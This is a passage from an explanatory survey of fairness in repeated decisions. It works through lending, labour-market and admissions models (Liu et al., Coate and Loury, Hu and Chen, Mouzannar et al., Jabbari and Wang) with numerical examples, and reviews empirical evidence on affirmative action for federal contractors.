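Liu and colleagues plot the change in the average against the share of the group that gets loans, and call the plot the outcome curve. Each extra loan goes to someone no more likely to repay than the last borrower, so the curve rises, flattens and then falls. In this example, it peaks at 50 loans and drops below zero after 84.

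A policy causes "active harm" if it lowers the group's average score. It causes "relative harm" if the average ends up lower than it would if the bank had no fairness rule and only maximised profit. Suppose a bank without a fairness rule earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. It needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even, so it lends to the top 20 and raises the average by 10.5 points.

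| Loans per 100 members of S | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Relative harm, because the bank lends too little |
| Between 20 and 56 | Improvement on the profit-maximising bank |
| Between 56 and 84 | Relative harm, although the average still rises |
| More than 84 | Active harm |

### Profit, parity and equal opportunity

In this model, a bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm, as long as the repayment chance it needs to break even is higher than the chance at which a borrower's expected score stays the same. In the example, these chances are 80% and 67%, so every loan the bank wants to make also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults, but earns only interest when she repays.

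The assumption can fail if someone else bears the bank's losses. If a guarantee reduced the loss on each default to $800, the bank would break even at 44% and lend to all 100 people. The group's average score would fall by 6 points.

The effect of parity depends partly on the size of the protected group, S. Suppose that outside S, 90% of people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 90% of people outside S and 20% of people in S. Parity requires it to lend to the same share of both groups.

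If there are 100 people in S and 900 outside it, raising the common rate from 50% to 51% adds one loan in S, with an expected loss of $1,500, and nine loans outside S, with an expected profit of $500 each. The bank therefore gains by raising the rate to 90%, which lowers the average score in S. If there are 400 people in S and 600 outside it, the same increase adds four loans with an expected loss and only six with an expected profit, so the bank stops at 50%, which happens to be the best rate for S.

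Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of good borrowers in each group. The table shows what a bank that otherwise maximises profit would do under each rule.

| S as a share of the population | Parity: loans per 100 members of S | Change in average score | Equal opportunity: loans per 100 members of S | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | −2.25 | 93 | −3.2 |
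| 22% | 90 | −2.25 | 50 | +12.75 |
| 40% | 50 | +12.75 | 50 | +12.75 |

Neither parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for group S. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can avoid active harm where parity causes it, if the two groups' score distributions differ only in their averages and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. They also find cases where parity helps the group and equal opportunity harms it.

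The improvement in the last row comes partly from denying loans to more people outside S. The share of them who get loans falls from 90% to 50% under parity and to 58% under equal opportunity.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the protected group. Suppose 40 of 100 people in S repay with probability 0.9 and the other 60 with probability 0.1, while outside S half repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. A profit-maximising bank lends to 40% of S and 50% of the others. Those loans reach 86% of the people in S who would repay but only 56% of those outside it, because so few of the people the bank rejects in S would have repaid. If S is a minority, the cheapest way for the bank to equalise these percentages is to cut lending in S from 40 loans per 100 people to about 26. Parity never reduces lending to S when the bank would otherwise lend to a smaller share of S than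 of everyone else.

A regulator could also fine the bank for the gap between the groups instead of forbidding it. Liu and colleagues show that the bank then chooses a policy between maximum profit and full compliance. In the first example, with 100 people in S and 900 outside, a fine of $1,000 for each percentage point of difference would make the bank lend to 50 people in S. The next loan would cost it $1,500 and save only $1,000 in fines. The remaining gap would be 40 points, but the average score in S would rise by the largest possible amount.

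These calculations assume that the bank judges everyone's score correctly. If it underestimates the scores in S, it lends too little to the group under all three policies, which strengthens the case for a fairness rule. Suppose the bank thinks the middle 30 people in S repay with probability 0.7, but the true probability is 0.85. A profit-maximising bank still lends to only 20 people. Fifty loans would now raise the average by 22.9 points, and 90 would raise it by 7.9 points instead of lowering it. Overestimating the scores would have the opposite effect.

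### Credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003 that the US Federal Reserve had published. Researchers usually call these FICO scores, after the best-known American credit score, but they are TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion, which range from 300 to 850. The study compared Black and non-Hispanic white people and set their shares of the population at 18% and 82%.

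The data also record whether people fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues used this to estimate the chance of repayment at each score. People with the same score had different estimated chances of repayment depending on their group, so the researchers used a separate curve for each group. They note that mismeasured scores could explain the difference.

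As in the example above, repayment added 75 points and default took away 150. The researchers tried two assumptions about the bank's losses.

| Loss on a default compared with profit on a repaid loan | Bank's break-even repayment chance | Active harm to the Black group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 80% | Under parity only |
| 10 times | 91% | Under none of the policies |

In the first case, parity made the bank lend to so many Black applicants that their expected average score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects on the average, and neither lowered it. When defaults cost the bank more, it lent to fewer white applicants, so parity required fewer loans to Black applicants.

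The simulation used real scores, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the data do not show how any loan affected anyone's score. The results are sensitive to these numbers. If a default took away only 75 points in the earlier example, a loan would help anyone with a repayment chance above 50%, and lending to all 100 people would raise the average by 21 points.

### Too many loans or the wrong borrowers

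Liu and colleagues do not cite the 2011 paper or its catalogue, although Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers. For earlier work on long-term effects, they cite economic arguments for affirmative action and research on predictive policing. Nothing in their paper suggests that its model derives from the self-fulfilling prophecy.

The two problems look alike to an outside observer. The table compares the careless form of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a bank picks members of S at random, with making too many loans to the same 100 people.

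| Bank's choice | Share of borrowers who repay | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 best applicants | 78% | +12.75 |
| 50 applicants at random | 64% | −3.0 |
| The 90 best applicants | 66% | −2.25 |

It is hard to tell a careless bank from an over-generous one by repayment rates alone, but the remedies are different. The careless bank could make the same number of loans with a good result if it chose better borrowers. The over-generous bank already chooses the best applicants first, so it can avoid the harm only by lending to fewer people or changing the terms of the loans.

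The self-fulfilling prophecy harms a group's reputation by leading people to draw a false conclusion about the rest of the group. The harm in the 2018 model doesn't depend on such a mistake, because the borrowers who default end up with lower credit scores themselves.

### The cost of being refused

In the model, a refusal does no harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a refused application may lower someone's credit score, but say the effect is small compared with a default. A refusal can do more harm in other ways, since the applicant may turn to a subprime lender or remain without the credit history that Blattner and Nelson found so important.

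To include this cost, one can subtract a penalty for everyone who doesn't get a loan. The table does so for the original example.

| Loans per 100 people | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 10 points | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +2.5 | −29.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 | +7.75 | −12.25 |
| 80 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −8.5 |
| 90 | −2.25 | −3.25 | −7.25 |

With a penalty of 10 points, 50 loans is still the best choice. With a penalty of 50, more lending is always better for the group's average, and the profit-maximising bank does the most damage. Liu and colleagues say their results still hold under such a change as long as the profit-maximising bank does not lower the group's average score. That condition fails in the last column. The warning about too many loans therefore depends on refusal being much less harmful than default.

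An average can also hide large differences between people. Going from 50 loans to 90 produces 20 more borrowers who repay and 20 more who default. The average score falls because a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as many points as repayment raises it. Whether the group is worse off overall depends on what people did with the money, which a credit score does not measure. Liu and colleagues say that many of their results would also hold for a broader measure of well-being, but someone would have to supply that measure. They leave the effects on individuals to future work.

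The comparison also favours the profit-maximising bank by assuming that it applies the same cutoff to both groups, which real lenders may not do. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that in 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. This comes from a press release by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, and a difference in refusals does not establish its cause. But if lenders do apply stricter standards to a group, they lend to it less than the model assumes, and a fairness rule has more room to help.

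Finally, the model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues chose one round because the people who design a lending system usually know when they will review it, and because wider economic changes may matter more over longer periods. A one-round model cannot show whether lower scores lead to fewer loans and then to even lower scores. The next section covers many-round models of this effect.

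### Different cutoffs for different groups

A bank will generally need a different cutoff for each group to satisfy parity or equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues warn that separate cutoffs may face legal challenges, and the obstacle is serious in American lending. Regulation B, the federal rule against credit discrimination, barred lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law made an exception (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The amended general rule, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, still bars lenders from using information to discriminate on a prohibited basis.

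One exception was for special purpose credit programs, which lenders can design for disadvantaged groups. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau's April 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for such a program. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

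A bank could still lower its cutoff for everyone, which would bring in more borrowers from S without considering group membership. The outcome curve would also apply in this case, because it depends only on how many people in S get loans and how likely they are to repay. A bank that lowered the cutoff too far could therefore cause active harm without a fairness rule.

### When the lender gains too

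Later researchers have placed the 2018 lending model within "performative prediction", the study of predictions that change the population they are about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that the model can easily be restated in the field's terms. The survey presents the model as a warning that helping a disadvantaged group can harm it in the long term, but does not mention that the fairness rule helps in some cases or that the model has only one round.

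In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who developed SELLF, use this framework to ask whether a lender that gives up profit for fairness might get some of it back. The lender chooses its cutoffs by giving fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1, and profit a weight of 1 − λ. On existing data, a fairer policy usually lowers the lender's profit. Then borrowers repay or default, their scores change, and everyone applies again under the same cutoffs. Valdrighi and colleagues compare the policies in this second round.

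For example, suppose a lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $500 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 83%. A loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying has an expected loss of $20. But if she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, and that loan has an expected profit of $40. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The expected profit in the second round is therefore 80% of $40, or $32, which more than covers the expected loss in the first.

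Valdrighi and colleagues prove when some fairer policy must be better than a less fair one for the lender, for fairness in the second round, or for both, and worse for neither. The main condition is that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves her, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused her. When this holds, giving fairness no weight, or only a very small one, is never the best choice.

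When the lender counts only the profits and losses on loans it makes, its expected gain from accepting such an applicant is

c(α⁺ − ᾱ),

where c is the loss on a default, ᾱ is the break-even repayment chance and α⁺ is her chance of repaying after she has repaid once. This is positive whenever repaying a loan makes someone more likely to repay the next.

The result leaves out the lender's losses from the first round. These losses are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point, but they grow as the cutoff falls. A lender would also have to keep its borrowers to benefit later. If the applicant in the example took her improved credit score to a competitor, the first lender would bear the $20 loss and the competitor would get the later profit.

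The theorem also depends on what "fairness" means. The version that Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, aims to reduce the worse-off group's rejection rate, which never requires the lender to accept fewer people from the other group. The egalitarian version aims to reduce the gap between the groups' rejection rates, and a gap of zero is statistical parity. To narrow the gap, the lender may turn away good customers from the better-off group. The theorem then holds only if the lender gains more from the worse-off group than it loses by turning those customers away, and if the worse-off group does not overtake the other.

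Valdrighi and colleagues tested both versions on the 2003 credit scores, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. A default cost the lender five times what it earned on a repaid loan. Repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50.

Under the Rawlsian version, the lender did better in the second round by lowering its cutoff for Black applicants, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed near 600. Under the egalitarian version, the cutoff for white applicants rose to about 700 when the fairness weight was near 0.4. The lost profit from the white majority outweighed the gains from Black applicants, so the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. The data therefore suggest that lending more to a disadvantaged group can pay for itself, but they don't show that enforcing parity does.

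The researchers then varied the reward for repayment under the Rawlsian version. The cutoff for Black applicants was about 655 when the lender ignored fairness. The last column shows the cutoff at the smallest fairness weight that no fairer policy could beat.

| Points gained by repaying | Repayment chance above which a loan raises a borrower's expected score | Fairness weights that a fairer policy could beat | Cutoff for Black applicants |
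|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 67% | below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 50% | below 0.27 | 550 |

The more a borrower gains by repaying, the lower the lender can set its cutoff and still benefit later. The penalty for refusal does not affect these figures, because in the model a refused applicant stays refused and costs the lender nothing, however far her score falls. The penalty would affect the average score of Black applicants, which the table does not show.

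A lower rejection rate therefore does not prove that the borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a small increase in the fairness weight can reduce unfairness without lowering people's chances of repaying, if the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. The same assumption prevents active harm in the 2018 model. If the lender lowers its cutoff below the borrower's break-even point, the new borrowers' scores will fall on average.

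### Better predictions about worse-off borrowers

A lender that judges itself by accuracy can also appear to improve because its loans have harmed borrowers. By this measure, refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake, just like lending to someone who defaults. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses her now and again in the next round, the second refusal has a 50% chance of being a mistake. If it lends to her now and she defaults, the damage to her finances might lower her chance of repaying another loan to 20%. Refusing her in the next round would then have only a 20% chance of being a mistake.

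Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with the same credit data. Each default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, and nothing could raise a score. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it accepted more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted, and their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy still improved when the fairness weight was small. A lender that counted only the profits and losses on its loans used the same cutoffs and had the same effect on borrowers, but it did not benefit.

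This comes closer to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy than over-lending in the 2018 model does, because the lender's own loans make its later refusals more accurate. It doesn't require malice or a careless choice of borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues cite the 2011 paper only as a source for statistical parity and do not connect their result to its catalogue.

A measure of fairness can improve while the people it is meant to protect become worse off. Equal opportunity counts a refusal as unfair only if the applicant would have repaid. If refusal damages people's finances more than a default would, a lender can reduce the number of unfair refusals by turning more people away. Some of them will become too poor to repay a loan, and refusing them again will no longer count as unfair.

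## Where do groups end up when decisions are repeated for years?

Over many rounds of decisions, two groups with the same abilities can become equal or remain permanently unequal. The same fairness rule can lead to either result, depending on how people respond to it. Economists studied this problem in the labour market decades before the "Catalog of Evils", and the computer scientists who took it up in 2018 drew on the economists' models.

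### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination means using a person's group to estimate something the decision-maker can't see, such as her skill. An employer can do this without disliking the group. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow published the founding models in 1972 and 1973. Phelps assumed that the available measures of productivity were noisier for minority workers, much as credit scores are for minority borrowers. Arrow showed that employers could discriminate even without such a difference. If they expect few members of a group to be skilled, they give the group fewer good jobs. Its members then have less reason to acquire skills, so fewer of them do, which confirms the employers' expectation.

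Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, used Arrow's idea to ask whether temporary affirmative action could permanently end such a belief. They call the belief a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in a sense closer to Merton's than to the catalogue's. The group really does become less skilled because of how employers treat it. The employers' records are accurate, and nobody picks the wrong members of the group.

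In their model, workers first decide whether to pay for training. Employers then decide who gets a better job, knowing each worker's group and an imperfect test result but not whether the worker has trained. Training costs have the same distribution in both groups.

This example uses the test accuracy from one of Coate and Loury's examples and adds dollar amounts. The better job is worth $7,000 to a worker. Training costs between $0 and $10,000, with workers spread evenly over that range. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, and untrained workers fail it 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. An employer gains $2,000 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses $3,000 by giving it to an untrained one, so it will give the job to a worker with an unclear result only if that worker is at least 60% likely to have trained.

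| | If employers accept unclear results | If employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained worker's chance of the job | 100% | 70% |
| Untrained worker's chance of the job | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | $5,600 | $4,900 |
| Workers who train | 56% | 49% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result has trained | 66% | 59% |

Each policy produces the evidence that justifies it, so employers could accept unclear results from people outside the protected group S and reject the same results from members of S, even though the groups started out identical. About 65% of outsiders and 34% of S would get the better job. No single employer could end this disparity by changing its own policy, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

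### Two outcomes of affirmative action

Suppose the government now requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group, and S is 5% of the workforce. An employer could comply by rejecting more outsiders or by accepting more members of S, including some who fail the test. Closing the gap by one percentage point costs the employer about $2,700 per 1,000 workers if it rejects outsiders with unclear results, and $1,500 if it accepts members of S who failed, so it accepts more members of S. Two outcomes are then consistent with everyone's choices.

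| | Stereotype ends | Stereotype survives |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who train | 56% | 56% |
| Members of S who train | 56% | 44% |
| Members of S who fail the test but get the job anyway | 0% | 21% |
| Share of each group in the better job | 65% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call the outcome in the last column "patronizing". A member of S who doesn't train now has a reasonable chance of getting the job anyway, which reduces the value of training to $4,400. Only 44% of S train, down from 49% before the policy, so to comply, employers must keep accepting people who fail. If the government lifted the requirement, employers would go back to rejecting unclear results from S.

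In this example, the group starts at 49%, falls to about 48% after one round and keeps falling towards 44%, so it will not reach the better outcome on its own. Even if the groups became equal, a small drop in training within S would start the same decline.

A modest change in the payoffs reverses the result. If the job is worth $6,000 to a worker and a trained worker brings the employer $2,700, 48% of outsiders and 42% of S train before the policy. Affirmative action then raises S to 48%, and it stays there after the government lifts the requirement. The two cases illustrate Coate and Loury's rough rule that affirmative action ends stereotypes if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the best possible incentives. Training costs $5,000 on average, and it is worth at most $4,800 in this case but $5,600 in the earlier one. The policy also works if employers learn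 very little from the test about who has trained.

Requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would avoid the problem, but Coate and Loury assume that a regulator can see only who gets the job. They suggest that paying workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them. They also warn that a policy could end a stereotype by lowering employers' opinion of the other group, so equality is not always an improvement.

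Affirmative action has done better in laboratory versions of such labour markets. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype ends. Where the theory predicted the patronizing outcome, participants invested more than predicted. The researchers attribute this to a "certainty effect", the extra weight people give to a sure result. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, subsidized employers for hiring workers from the group that faced discrimination. This practically eliminated discrimination, and the size and duration of the subsidy made little difference. Choices made in a laboratory session are only a rough guide to how people decide on years of schooling.

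### Parity for entry-level jobs

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) proposed requiring statistical parity only at the start of a career. In its model, young people choose how much education to get, and firms then hire some of them for temporary entry-level jobs under the parity rule. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms hire anyone with a good enough record and no fairness rule applies.

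Each group has a reputation, the share of all its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. A better reputation makes education cheaper for the next generation. Hu and Chen base this on evidence that people in groups with lower social standing have fewer resources for acquiring skills.

The groups have the same range of abilities, so parity brings in the ablest people from each, and the recruits differ only in how many are qualified. Suppose 80% of the recruits from outside S are qualified, but only 50% of those from S. Qualified recruits do well 90% of the time and the others 60%. Then 84% of the outsiders and 75% of the recruits from S do well, so a 30-point gap in qualifications becomes a 9-point gap in results. If the next generation's gap in qualifications is at most 9 points, its gap in results will be under 3 points. Hu and Chen prove that the gap eventually disappears,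 and by then firms would hire equal shares of both groups even without the rule.

The proof requires that a gap in results never produce a larger gap in qualifications. If reputation had a stronger effect on the cost of education, the groups might not converge.

Without the entry rule, a firm might require the same level of education from everyone. Education costs members of S more, so fewer of them would meet the standard. The group's reputation would stay low, education would stay more expensive for its members, and the gap between groups could last indefinitely.

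Hu and Chen also prove that when firms want more skilled workers than they can find, the equal outcome makes some people better off and nobody worse off than unrestricted hiring. They reason that the outsiders who lose temporary entry-level jobs under the rule would not have won permanent ones. This reasoning seems to leave out the wages those people would have earned in the temporary jobs.

### Can individual fairness lock in inequality?

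Hu and Chen use their model to criticise individual fairness. Suppose a man outside S and a woman in S have the same ability, but a degree would cost him $20,000 and her $40,000. He gets the degree and she decides against it. An employer whose similarity metric is based on education can treat them very differently and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition every year. The employer takes their qualifications as given, but people partly choose their qualifications, and those choices reflect how earlier employers treated each group.

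A defender of the 2011 rule can answer that the employer has used the wrong metric. A metric based on ability would put these two people at distance 0. If ability has the same distribution in both groups, the Earthmover distance between the groups is also 0, and individual fairness requires equal selection rates, which Hu and Chen also recommend for entry-level jobs. Employers can't observe ability directly, but Dwork and colleagues' method of fair affirmative action could match the strongest people in S with the strongest people outside it.

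Hu and Chen anticipate part of this answer in a footnote, where they accept that a metric can take account of group membership and even justify affirmative action. They object that it still doesn't account for how hiring standards change people's decisions to invest in education. That is true, but it is equally true of statistical parity, which lowered investment in the patronizing outcome. Their criticism is strongest against a metric based on current qualifications, which an employer would probably choose if nobody objected.

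Hu and Chen also call the reputation loop a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in an earlier version of the paper, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017). They take the theory behind the loop from Phelps and Arrow, and cite the 2011 paper for individual fairness and its metrics.

### Accepting more people or fewer

*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) leaves out the details of the labour market and considers any institution, such as a college, that repeatedly selects people and can tell perfectly who is qualified. Suppose 60% of a stronger group and 40% of a weaker one are qualified. The institution can achieve parity in two ways.

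| | Selected per 100 people in the stronger group | Selected per 100 people in the weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 60 qualified | 40 qualified |
| Parity by accepting more people | 60 qualified | 40 qualified, 20 unqualified |
| Parity by accepting fewer people | 40 qualified | 40 qualified |

The institution either accepts a third of the weaker group's unqualified members or turns away a third of the stronger group's qualified ones. Its choice depends on the groups' sizes and on what it gains or loses from each person. Suppose a qualified person brings in $1,000 and an unqualified one costs $2,000. If the stronger group makes up 80% of a population of 1,000, raising the common selection rate by one percentage point adds eight qualified people and two unqualified ones. The institution gains $4,000, so it accepts more people. If the groups are equal in size, the same increase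 adds five of each and the institution loses $5,000, so it accepts fewer.

Each round of selection changes how many people are qualified in the next. If π is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀.

Here f₁ is the share of a group's qualified people who remain qualified, and f₀ is the share of its unqualified people who become qualified. In a college, the people before and after would be successive classes of applicants, not the same individuals. Both shares depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selects from the group. Mouzannar and colleagues allow almost any such relationship, as long as it is the same for both groups.

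Suppose that, without a fairness rule, a group with more than half its members qualified rises to 80% qualified over time, while a group with fewer falls to 20%. The table shows where the two groups would end up.

| | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 80% | 20% |
| Parity by accepting fewer people | 20% | 20% |
| Parity by accepting more people, if the groups become equal | 80% | 80% |
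| Parity by accepting more people, if they do not | 80% | less than 80% |

When the institution accepts fewer people, it still treats the weaker group as it would without a rule. That group declines to 20%, and the stronger group ends up at 20% too. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that this kind of parity leads to equality under a mild condition: whatever the selection rates, qualified people must be at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. The weaker group must also not start exactly at a tipping point, which is 50% in this example.

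When the institution accepts more people, the stronger group still rises to 80%. The weaker group catches up only if selecting its unqualified members leads enough people to become qualified, as might happen at a college that teaches them well. In the patronizing outcome, the opposite happened, because easier access to good jobs gave people less reason to train. Mouzannar and colleagues connect this to a dispute about the "mismatch hypothesis", the claim that selecting unqualified people through affirmative action can reduce the number who are qualified over time. In their model, either side could be right, depending on how people respond.

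A fairness rule can also do harm when the groups would have become equal without it. If the institution meets the rule by accepting fewer people, the groups still become equal, but the institution loses money along the way. If it accepts more people, the groups may stay unequal, or they may become equal so much sooner that the institution gains overall.

These changes may take decades. Mouzannar and colleagues point out that 13% of American men and 8% of American women held a bachelor's degree in 1967, and that by 2015 the shares were almost equal, at 32% and 33%.

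### Limited places, luck and departing users

In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, an institution can select as many people as it likes. In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) fixed the number of places and found that even a perfectly accurate rule can exclude a group. Their example has 100 people in a protected group, 200 others and 50 places, which go to the people with the highest scores. In each round, a group's average score falls by half and then rises by five times the share of its members who got a place.

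Any small lead for the larger group then grows until the protected group gets no places and its average approaches zero. The other group's average settles at 2.5. With parity, both averages settle at about 1.67. The sum of everyone's scores is 500 in both cases, so parity redistributes the benefit of the places without reducing it. Parity works so well here because Paaßen and colleagues assume that a place raises a group's average by the same amount whoever gets it. Their model also leaves out the possibility that easier access discourages effort. They describe the model as "not necessarily realistic" and use it only to show that a perfectly accurate rule can preserve inequality.

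Groups that start out equal may not stay equal. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model two initially identical groups applying to a college that always admits the most qualified applicants and treats equally qualified people alike, regardless of group. Chance soon puts one group ahead, especially when the groups are small. If each person has an even chance of becoming highly qualified, the share who do so typically differs by about 10 percentage points between two groups of 50 people and by about 1 point between two groups of 5,000.

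These gaps appear and disappear repeatedly, and they last longer when college matters more to a person's prospects. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, the gaps become permanent if members of the leading group have even a slight extra chance of becoming or staying highly qualified, perhaps through better connections. A regulator who stopped checking once two groups were equal could therefore miss a gap that opened later.

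People can also leave. Mouzannar and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Tatsunori Hashimoto and co-authors as a model of users who are more likely to abandon a service when it works badly for them. Suppose a speech-recognition app starts with 900 users from one group and 100 from another, and keeps 95% of the first group and 85% of the second each month. With no new users, the smaller group's share falls from 10% to under 3% in a year. The company then has less data about that group and less reason to improve the service for it. Hashimoto and co-authors proposed a training method to stop the difference in retention from growing.

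Alexander D'Amour and co-authors used computer simulations in *Fairness is not static* (2020) to study repeated decisions about bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention. They concluded that analysing a single step does not fully show the long-term consequences.

### Lending as an investment

In 2020, Xueru Zhang and co-authors studied how the share of qualified people in each group changes when a decision-maker applies the same kind of fairness rule in every round. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) cite this work as evidence that repeatedly imposing parity or equal opportunity can stall progress or widen the gap. They propose aiming instead to bring the groups' average scores close together.

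Jabbari and Wang prove that a lender may have to give up nearly all its profit to equalise the groups' average scores in a single round, even if the groups' scores are almost identical to begin with. In their model, which closely follows the one-step lending model, every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. Lending to good customers in the better-off group therefore raises that group's average and can widen the gap.

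When lending is repeated over many rounds, they recommend lending to everyone whose score is likely to rise, even at an initial loss. With the numbers from the one-step lending example, an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, but the lender expects to lose $500 on her first loan. As her score rises, later loans to her become profitable. Scores have a maximum, so people in both groups who keep improving eventually reach it, and the gap between the groups closes. The lender uses the same standard for both groups and never has to enforce parity.

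Jabbari and Wang can prove more when the lender is slower to react to failure. If the lender changes a person's score after every loan, they prove only that the gap narrows, and they must assume that borrowers rarely default. If it gives each person several tries before changing the score, they prove that the gap can become as small as the lender likes without losing profit. That proof assumes that selection raises people's scores on average, so it does not cover harm from over-lending.

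They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy earned more than a policy that maximised profit in each round, and it reduced the gap between the groups.

The result is encouraging for a patient lender that can absorb early losses. However, the lender never selects people whose scores would probably fall, so the policy does not help the worst-off members of either group. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that they leave out limits on the number of people a decision-maker can select, as in college admissions. Paaßen and colleagues found that when places are limited, the leading group could end up with all of them.

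### Federal contractors after the rule ended

Hu and Chen predict that a temporary rule can have permanent effects, but in the patronizing outcome employers return to their old standards as soon as the rule ends. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American firms that were subject to affirmative action for only part of the time.

Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon B. Johnson issued in 1965, required federal contractors to make a "good faith" effort to employ minority workers in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to identify jobs with too few minority workers and set goals and timetables. The requirement ended when the firm no longer held a contract. The government inspected few workplaces, about 1% of those covered in 2004, and had barred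 only 43 companies from federal work by 2001.

Miller used the reports that larger private employers filed on the race of their workers from 1978 to 2004. His main sample has 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped for good, as far as the data show. He compared changes in the Black share of their employees with changes at workplaces that never held a contract.

| Period | Average yearly change in the Black share of employees |
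|---|---|
| Before the first contract | about 0 |
| After the first contract | +0.18 percentage points |
| Before contractor status ended | +0.32 percentage points |
| After contractor status ended | +0.17 percentage points |

In the five years after a workplace first became subject to the rule, the Black share rose by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of about 14%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the rule stopped applying. There was no trend before the first contract, which suggests that these workplaces were not already changing.

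Miller found little sign that the hope of winning new contracts was why former contractors kept hiring more Black workers. A workplace's Black share did not predict whether it would get its first contract, and the increase lasted just as well at firms that never won another. Former contractors also tended to shrink, which could raise the Black share without any new Black workers, but the pattern was similar at those that grew.

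The persistence supports the idea that a temporary rule can have lasting effects, but probably not for the reason in Hu and Chen's model. Each contract affected one employer, so it would hardly have changed the reward for education in the wider labour market. Miller suggests that firms responded by improving how they found and assessed applicants, for example through job tests, trained personnel staff or links with schools, and kept these methods afterwards, though his evidence for this is only suggestive. Employers may also have changed their beliefs about Black workers after hiring more of them, as in the experiments on learning from selected people. Coate and Loury's model leaves out both possibilities, because its employers can't improve the test and already hold accurate beliefs.

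Miller had no data on workers' skills or performance, so he could not check whether the contractors had lowered their standards. If they had done so only to comply, the Black share would probably have leveled off or fallen once the rule no longer applied.

Other studies of such rules did not find that the gains kept growing. Fidan Ana Kurtulus, who used some of the same data, estimated an immediate increase of less than 0.1 percentage points that disappeared within a few years. Conrad Miller argues that such comparisons understate the effect because they count former contractors as unaffected. In a 2012 study of police departments, Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal found that court-ordered hiring quotas increased the share of Black officers. After the quotas ended, the share stopped growing but did not fall.

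The effect on contractors may also have disappeared in later years. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, applied a design based on Conrad Miller's contractor study to data from 2000 to 2014. Becoming a contractor had no effect on hiring or on the share of employees from any minority group. Because the designs are similar, the difference in results probably comes from the period or the data.

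President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation could test the economic models better because it affected all contractors at once. They employed about a quarter of American workers, so a change in their hiring could alter what people expect to gain from training.

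## Can decisions be designed for fairness in the long run?

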